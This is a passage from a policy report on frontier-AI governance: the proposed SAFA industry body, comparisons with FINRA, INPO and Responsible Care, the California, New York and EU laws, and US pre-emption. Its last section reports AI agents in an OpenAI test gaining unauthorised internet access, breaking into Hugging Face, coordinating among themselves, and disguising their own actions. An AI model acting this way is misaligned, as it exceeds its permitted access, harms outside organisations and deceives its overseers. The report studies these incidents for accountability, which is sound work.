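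Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies meant to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its sources gave the tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They described four functions, which 李 sets out:

- supporting third-party tests of models before deployment
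- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how labs should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors.

The working group had not decided who could join SAFA or whether it should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing for the government. Some members of the group thought CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add their own tests, but the group had not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

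The group was also discussing who might run SAFA, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was on a list of possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached everyone it was considering. Barnes would bring rare expertise, but SAFA would have to keep her out of any decision on whether to accredit METR or its competitors.

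As of early December 2026, the three companies do not appear to have launched SAFA or published a charter or member list. Their reported timetable gives them a few more months. The White House accord, signed five days after the SAFA report, would create immediate work for a body that accredits auditors.

### FINRA and the brokers

A brokerage firm that deals with the American public has to belong to FINRA. SAFA's founders would find this requirement the hardest part of FINRA to copy, because it comes from a statute. Thomas explains that FINRA covers more than 3,000 competing firms, has a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees, and can set common standards for those firms without breaking antitrust law.

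The SEC approves FINRA's rules. A major change goes out for public comment first and often takes a few months. A minor one takes effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. An AI body with the same two procedures could replace an outdated benchmark in a day but would have to seek public comment before adding a new ground for blocking a release.

FINRA examines its members and can fine them, suspend them or permanently bar them from the business. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The Constitution limits how much government power a private body can exercise alone, so an American AI body with legal force would need a public agency to oversee it.

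However, FINRA's record is mixed. Brad Bennett, who once ran its enforcement, says that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but, strikingly, labelled none in the first year. Kahn reports that SLCG, a consultancy that advises on securities litigation, found at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label, though SLCG's clients may gain from a harsher view of brokers.

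Members of FINRA's predecessor took advantage of the market they were supposed to police. In 1994 researchers noticed that Nasdaq dealers rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. If every dealer uses only even eighths, the gap between the buying and selling price can't fall below 25 cents, and investors pay the difference. The SEC responded by requiring more seats for the public on the governing board. Compulsory membership prevents firms from escaping the rules, but it doesn't ensure that the body is strict.

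### INPO and the nuclear plants

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 convinced American utilities that one badly run plant could ruin the whole industry. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. The political scientist Joseph Rees (1994) called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Federal law also gives reactor owners a financial stake in each other's safety. If an accident costs more than the plant's private insurance covers, the owners of every other American reactor must contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor.

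INPO sends a team to inspect each plant roughly every two years. Some of the inspectors come from other utilities, so they can recognize a poorly run control room and take good ideas back to their own plants. INPO grades the plants and keeps the grades from the public, but shares them with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. There, the head of a plant with a poor grade has to face colleagues whose own businesses that plant puts at risk. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and charges more for plants with bad grades.

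Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its owner did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board bluntly that management was to blame, and the top executives soon left. In Rees's account, INPO could persuade utilities partly because they all knew what the NRC might do if persuasion failed.

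Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply during the 1980s, and Rees gives INPO much of the credit. How much it deserves is hard to say, because every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, which leaves no comparison group, and because the NRC had also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident.

The utilities also competed with each other less than AI labs do. In the 1980s most of them sold electricity in separate territories, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without learning anything that would win customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods would almost certainly learn something useful to OpenAI. So SAFA would have to rely on its own staff or on outside auditors, and would lose much of what made INPO's visits work.

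### Responsible Care and the chemical companies

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. The association required its members to accept principles and codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. In the early years, though, each company reported on its own progress, no outsider verified the reports, and the association did not punish members that fell short.

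Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They used the government's public inventory of toxic emissions to follow some 3,600 facilities from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business, which let them compare members with non-members even though members tended to be larger.

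The companies that joined already polluted more than their peers. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and some results suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that a programme without explicit sanctions attracts companies that want its good reputation without spending the money to earn it. Because companies chose whether to join, the study can't rule out that members would have done even worse outside the programme. But it is much better evidence than the association's own reports.

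Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% but cut its accidents by roughly two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms its neighbours. An AI body with no sanctions might similarly help labs prevent failures that embarrass them, such as an agent breaking into a customer's systems, but do little about dangers that would mainly harm everyone else.

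In the mid-2000s the association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, in effect admitting that the original design was too weak.

### Measuring SAFA against the precedents

The two bodies with real influence over their members had several features that Responsible Care lacked in its early years. With only three cases, nobody can tell which features are essential and which merely help.

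| Condition | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies can't easily stay outside | Yes, by law | Yes, in effect, because of the insurer and the NRC | No | No, and membership is undecided |
| Someone else inspects them | FINRA's examiners | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | No, members reported on themselves | Accredited auditors, with SAFA's own role undecided |
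| A breach is costly | Fines, suspension or a permanent bar | Higher premiums, and embarrassment before peers | Rarely | Not set out |
| A public authority stands behind the body | The SEC | The NRC | Regulators existed but did not supervise the programme | No |
| One member's failure hurts the rest | Weakly | Strongly | Partly | Partly |

SAFA does best on the last condition. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its strongest models in June, OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of its next model, hoping to avoid the same treatment, according to Axios. So the labs suffer from one another's troubles. But they can also profit from them, because customers who can't use one lab's model may well switch to another's.

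It does worst on public backing. The obvious remedy is a federal statute, and Thomas proposes that Congress create a supervising agency and require every company above a certain size to join the industry body. Kahn points out that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies. It would be an odd substitute, though, because it regulates securities, and releasing a model isn't a securities trade.

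Even without a statute, SAFA could raise the value of membership, V in the calculation above. Large customers or government departments might agree to buy only from labs approved by an accredited auditor. Insurers could do for SAFA what they do for INPO, but Thomas doubts that they are ready. Private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million, and cyber insurers took decades to improve their customers' security, mostly by requiring simple precautions such as prompt software updates.

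Funding is an awkward problem for a body as small as SAFA. FINRA's budget averages no more than about $430,000 per firm, so it can afford to lose one. If three labs paid equal shares of SAFA's costs, expelling one would remove a third of its income. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe the closest parallel to labs paying their own evaluators as the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would let labs pay for shared testing equipment but keep industry money away from whoever defines "safe", whereas SAFA, as reported, would have the labs help define it.

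They also warn that, unlike FINRA, such a body would attract spies, much as METR has attracted hackers, and that some of its findings would be national security secrets. This is a good reason to leave tests for weapons to CAISI, which can handle classified material, and to give SAFA the rest.

A voluntary SAFA could do some of its planned jobs well. Labs have little reason to resist a common format for incident reports, and an accredited auditor is more credible than one a lab picks for itself. SAFA would probably find it harder to discipline a founder. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. Hassabis's remark that frontier status would carry "significant prestige" is therefore a little worrying, because Responsible Care offered,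 roughly, prestige without inspection.

### Do common standards protect the biggest labs?

Two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The fear is that large labs will choose rules they already follow, and that smaller rivals will have to pay for tests, auditors and paperwork out of much lower revenues.

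Developers of open-weight models also complain that a rule can be impossible for them to follow even if it costs nothing. For example, Hassabis wants labs to help fix critical flaws discovered after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can fix a flaw for every user overnight, but one that has published the weights can't change the copies people have downloaded.

The usual reply is that standards can be limited to models above a capability threshold. Hassabis would exempt every model below it, including those from start-ups and universities. In 李's account, the first round of assessments leaves out Meta and many open-weight developers, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Thomas adds that compliance would keep few competitors out because it costs little compared with training a frontier model. This answers most of the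 complaint about cost, at least for now. Another reason to doubt that such rules simply favour large companies is that Zuckerberg and Huang, who run two of the largest in the industry, resisted the federal version when they could have been expected to welcome it.

The body also has to decide whether to change the threshold over time. If it stays fixed at the ability of today's best models to help with a biological attack, start-ups and perhaps universities will reach it as training gets cheaper, and they will lose their exemption. If the body instead raises the threshold as the frontier advances, small developers will stay exempt, but a model that everyone thought dangerous enough to test in 2026 could go untested in 2028. Raising it would make sense only if defences, such as vaccines or better-secured software, had improved.

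For open-weight models, the fairest rule would probably specify the harm to prevent and let each developer choose the means. A developer could meet it by removing dangerous biology from the training data, so that users have less to unlock. Some models might still fail because nobody knows how to make them safe once the weights are public, and a safety body should be willing to tell a developer so. Open-weight developers would have more reason to accept such a verdict from a board if they had seats on it. In July, Hassabis proposed giving them seats, but whether they will have any at SAFA is undecided.

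## Laws written for frontier developers

A lab can decline to join SAFA or leave it, but it can avoid a statute only by giving up customers where the law applies. California, New York and the European Union each have a law aimed at the most capable models. The two American laws are nearly identical and rely mostly on disclosure. The European law covers more models and more kinds of harm, and its enforcer can order a model off the market.

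### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It also applies to companies based outside the state, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects California to enforce it against any developer that sells there (*California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*).

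SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such a model counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and most of the duties fall on large developers. Under the full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every stage of training counts towards the total. If a lab uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so its model is covered even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

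CSIS found that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI listed only three models above California's training-compute threshold for a "frontier model": Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. By Anthropic's own figures, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fall below the threshold. If those figures include all the later stages of training, some of the most capable models are not "frontier models" under California law. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes a yearly review of the law's definitions. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, but the department can only advise the legislature.

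A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and justify the change. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal deployment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

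Catastrophic risk here covers only a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human supervision, or evaded control. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

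The developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but only those whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior with power over the problem. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give those who use it monthly updates on their complaints. Employees in other jobs have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which is less useful when the danger they have noticed is legal, because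 it mainly protects people who report lawbreaking.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them into law on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

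The amendments to New York's RAISE Act brought it close to California's law. The two laws have the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

New York is stricter than California about reporting incidents. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it can't gain time by delaying a formal finding. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

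The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also creates a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with the office and paying a share of its costs. The statement covers little more than the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day. But the companies pay for a supervisor they didn't choose, which avoids one of SAFA's problems. The office can also write rules, including new reporting requirements, without waiting for the legislature, and this may be the most important power in the Act because the field changes quickly.

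The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens can't sue under the Act. It also has no whistleblower protection, because legislators removed that clause from the first version. CSIS calls this a missed opportunity, which seems right because the protection would impose little burden.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

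The EU's rules begin at a much lower level of computing power and have no revenue threshold. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than roughly 10²³ operations have basic duties on technical documentation and copyright. The Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ poses "systemic risk", and the European Commission can also designate a smaller model it considers dangerous enough. Epoch AI's list for May 2026 had about fifteen models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so on those estimates the EU's strictest rules covered around six times as many models as California's.

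A company that provides a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, with comments from companies and civil society groups. The Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show compliance another way.

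The Code's safety chapter looks much like a company safety framework with a regulator added. A signatory writes a framework, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and reports on each model it puts on the market to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the signatory can't find anyone qualified. According to CSIS, industry representatives objected that the evaluator rule went further than the Act, while Bengio, who helped lead the drafting, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

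The Code also differs from the American laws in who sees the documents. Signatories send the AI Office their full reports but must publish summaries only where that helps assess or reduce a risk. European regulators may therefore learn more than California's do, while the European public may learn less than the public in California.

Most of the leading developers signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and no large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. It still has to obey the Act if it offers a systemic-risk model in Europe. A year later, Meta signed the much vaguer White House accord.

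| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models | The same, plus a filing with the state | Evaluate models, mitigate risks, secure models |
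| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (Code) |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff who manage these risks | None | The EU's general whistleblowing directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
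| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a state office | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

The penalties differ greatly in size. Three per cent of turnover exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum of €600 million. California's $1 million is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to face it. In Ayres and Braithwaite's calculation, a penalty this small deters a breach only when compliance is cheap or bad publicity costs far more than the fine. However, SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations, so a court might find several in one episode.

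### One developer under all three laws

Suppose a San Francisco company called Tern has $2 billion in revenue and customers in New York and Europe. In spring 2027, it trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

Tern must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the EU threshold. Tern must already have a framework on its website to satisfy both American states, and a current disclosure statement on file in New York.

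Its tests then show that the model could help a novice build a biological weapon. Neither state requires Tern to report this the same day, because a dangerous ability does not count as an incident. If staff are already using the model, the Office of Emergency Services and the New York office will learn of the risk from Tern's next summary on internal deployment. The public will learn of it from a report when Tern releases the model, though Tern may redact the report to protect trade secrets or public safety. In Europe, Tern must give the AI Office a full account of the risk and of what it has done to reduce it.

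Nobody in California can use SB 53 to forbid the release. If Tern's framework promises strong safeguards for such a model and Tern releases it without them, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. New York can keep the model out only if Tern hasn't paid its share or filed its statement, which doesn't cover safety.

The Commission has more power. Tern doesn't need its approval before release, but the Commission can demand documents, test the model itself and require Tern to reduce the risk. It can also evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying in September 2026 that it could also withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases". These powers are the closest thing to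 a veto in the three laws, but they would keep the model only from European customers.

Some months after the release, unsupervised agents running on Tern's model break into a medical supplier and do $40 million of damage, but nobody is hurt. Tern probably has nothing to report in California or New York. The damage is far below the $1 billion threshold, and the other kinds of critical incident require an injury, a death, or a model that deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Under the EU Code, Tern would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

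Suppose the agents had escaped Tern's control, the attack had shut down a hospital, and a patient had died. Tern would have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in both states if other patients were in imminent danger. The Code allows ten days for a death but only two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, which might well include a hospital shutdown.

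Tern's first incident suggests that the definitions in these laws matter more than the deadlines, which commentary tends to compare. A 72-hour deadline doesn't help if nobody has to report the incident. The hacking incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 looked much more like the $40 million case than like a catastrophe.

### Disclosure, promises and outside standards

These laws mix three kinds of duty, and people who call a law "strong" or "weak" often have only one of them in mind.

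SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require developers to disclose what they do to the public or the state. For example, a developer's framework must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but the developer could meet that requirement by writing that it uses none. Both laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban makes the disclosures more valuable because a company that exaggerates its safeguards now risks legal consequences.

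Both states require a large developer to "comply with" its own framework and can fine it for failing to, which makes the company's promises legally binding. Suppose that Tern's framework promises two rounds of outside jailbreak testing before release. If Tern carries out only one, it has broken the law, even though a rival that promised no such testing could legally do none.

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this part of SB 53. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group said OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and admitted that the wording was unclear. Under SB 53, a company accused of violating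 its own policy can use the policy's vague wording as a defence.

A duty to meet an outside standard is the most demanding, because the company doesn't decide what counts as safe enough. Only the EU imposes one. Its Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, and the Commission can conclude that a company has done too little even if it fully followed its own policy. The standard is still rather loose, because the Code lets each signatory set its own criteria for acceptable risk, and neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. It will be unclear how much the outside standard adds until the Commission rejects a signatory's criteria.

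California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS reports that the shutdown rule was among the bill's most controversial provisions and that none of the newer state bills includes it.

### How company policies became law

California's legislators openly modeled SB 53 on what companies were already doing. In the bill's opening findings, they describe safety frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had "already voluntarily established". They add that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or inadequate, so the state needed to make reporting mandatory. New York's legislators copied most of the passage.

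Publishing a safety framework went from Anthropic's own practice to a pledge in Seoul to a legal requirement in two years. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of experts, who recommended transparency. The EU's Code and SB 53 followed within three months of each other. CSIS attributes their similarity more to shared people than to one government copying another. The same few companies commented on all these texts, and some of the same researchers helped write them.

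The bills tended to lose provisions that went beyond industry practice. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that this date would give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires developers to say whether they used outsiders. New York dropped a similar rule after fierce opposition. Illinois is the exception so far. By June 2026, its legislators had approved SB 315, which requires outside evaluation.

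Writing industry practice into law has advantages. Companies already know how to comply, and developers with weaker practices have to catch up. A company can also no longer quietly drop its framework, because the law requires it to have one and to explain material changes. But no American regulator has to approve the framework, so companies can still rewrite the commitments the law requires them to follow.

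### Enforcement so far

There is little public evidence on how well SB 53 is working. Incident reports and internal-risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised report on incidents isn't due until January 2027. New York's first such report is due a year later.

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power under the EU AI Act to demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It also opened a complaints tool for the public and a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The EU has postponed other parts of the Act, including the rules on high-risk uses of AI, but the delay doesn't directly affect these powers.

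The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received requests, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties, and that supervision had been very co-operative until then.

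OpenAI and Anthropic received further questions after their agents broke into outside systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly governs models on the European market, but some of the break-ins happened during testing. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and what they had changed in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone or restricted a model under these powers.

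The AI Office may not have enough people to go much further. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and others also told EU leaders in an open letter that the strictest duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used. This is a serious weakness in a law with a computing threshold, because a company that understates its figure might escape the strictest rules, and the AI Office would need its own expertise to notice.

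### China's rules

China's existing rules come closer to requiring a licence than any of these laws do. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. It has also had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. The assessments deal largely with a model's output, especially on politics, and the 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. A Chinese lab could therefore face stricter checks than an American one before launching a chatbot, but looser checks on a dangerous internal model. That may change, since China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems,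 as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). It isn't yet clear whether those standards will cover loss of control.

### The American dispute over pre-emption

No federal statute requires an American frontier developer to publish a framework, test a model or report an incident. Yet the federal government has spent much of the past two years trying to stop states from imposing such duties, partly through pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. But that December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told agencies to consider withholding some funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would replace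 existing and future state laws.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law, but Congress has to pass that law or authorize an agency to make rules with the same effect. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the privacy group EPIC makes this argument and has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025. The task force could instead argue in court that a state law unduly burdens interstate commerce. It would have to overcome *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's welfare standards for pork although most of the affected farms were in other states.

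The policy arguments over pre-emption are more evenly balanced. Supporters say that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China, and that the strictest large state would end up setting the rules for the whole country. Opponents answer that Congress has enacted nothing to replace the state laws. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

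The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is rather weak for frontier models at present. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes New York's Act as another unique state standard, but a developer can write one framework for both New York and California and meet both incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Small companies are exempt from most of these requirements. California's SB 53 also allows the state to let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of its own. The complaint is stronger for the hundreds of state bills on other uses of AI, and it would become stronger for frontier models if Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts each added different audit rules.

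On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill that would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, it would require audits of the leading labs twice a year. The bill would also write some existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats quickly opposed it (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

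On frontier safety alone, this might be a good exchange, because neither California nor New York requires any audit. But three years is a long time to stop the states from responding to new dangers, given that GPT-4 had been out for less than three months three years before the draft appeared.

A stricter Senate bill, proposed on 24 September by Democrats Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A month-long breach could cost $7.5 million and a year-long one about $91 million, compared with up to $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

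Neither proposal had become law by early December. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that this could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. Trump can still veto a bill he considers too strict, and a Democratic majority has little reason to give up the state laws for a weak federal standard.

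## How each layer responded to the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. The known damage was small, but the incidents show how quickly labs notice that they have lost control of a model, whom they tell, and what governments can do about it.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

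Two months before the worst of these incidents, the Frontier Model Forum, in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguished three activities that people often confuse:

- Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among labs, researchers and governments, usually before anything has gone wrong.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority that a particular event meets a set definition. The information mostly flows one way, and usually a law requires it.
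- Incident response is the work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering.

Suppose a lab discovers that its agents are exchanging messages when they should be working alone. Warning other labs to look for the same thing is information sharing, notifying a regulator is incident reporting, and stopping the agents is incident response.

The Forum wants reporting duties to have narrow, concrete triggers, because too many minor reports could make the serious ones easy to miss. It would let labs share near misses and early warnings voluntarily, and it expects them to share less if doing so can create a legal duty to report. It also objects to deadlines so short that companies must explain an incident before they understand it. These are sensible points, though the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports.

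### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never meant to release on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which a model has to break into software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another, but they gained both, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found they had accessed five customer datasets.

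Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alarm at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in its research systems, which the agents had also broken into. On 20 July the two companies compared findings and discovered that they were investigating some of the same stolen credentials. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its models were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

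In that first statement OpenAI (2026) called the prototype a "pre-release model". A week later it corrected this and added that the agents had also entered four accounts on other services. The first statement was incomplete and partly misleading, but other companies could act on it five weeks before OpenAI published its full report. A reporting law could address the Forum's worry about deadlines by requiring a short notice first and an explanation later.

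### What METR found

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

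The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already work out the expected answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of the trouble. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment. One of them hesitated until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and then treated the message as authorisation. Others declined to take part.

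The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had managed to disguise some of its actions, though always on a small scale.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and excluded the events of May, the intrusion into its own systems, and how well it had handled any of it. The last omission matters most for accountability. OpenAI could also redact anything non-public, although Wijk and colleagues reported that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they flagged. They had to rely on AI tools, which they described as often unreliable, for much of the reading.

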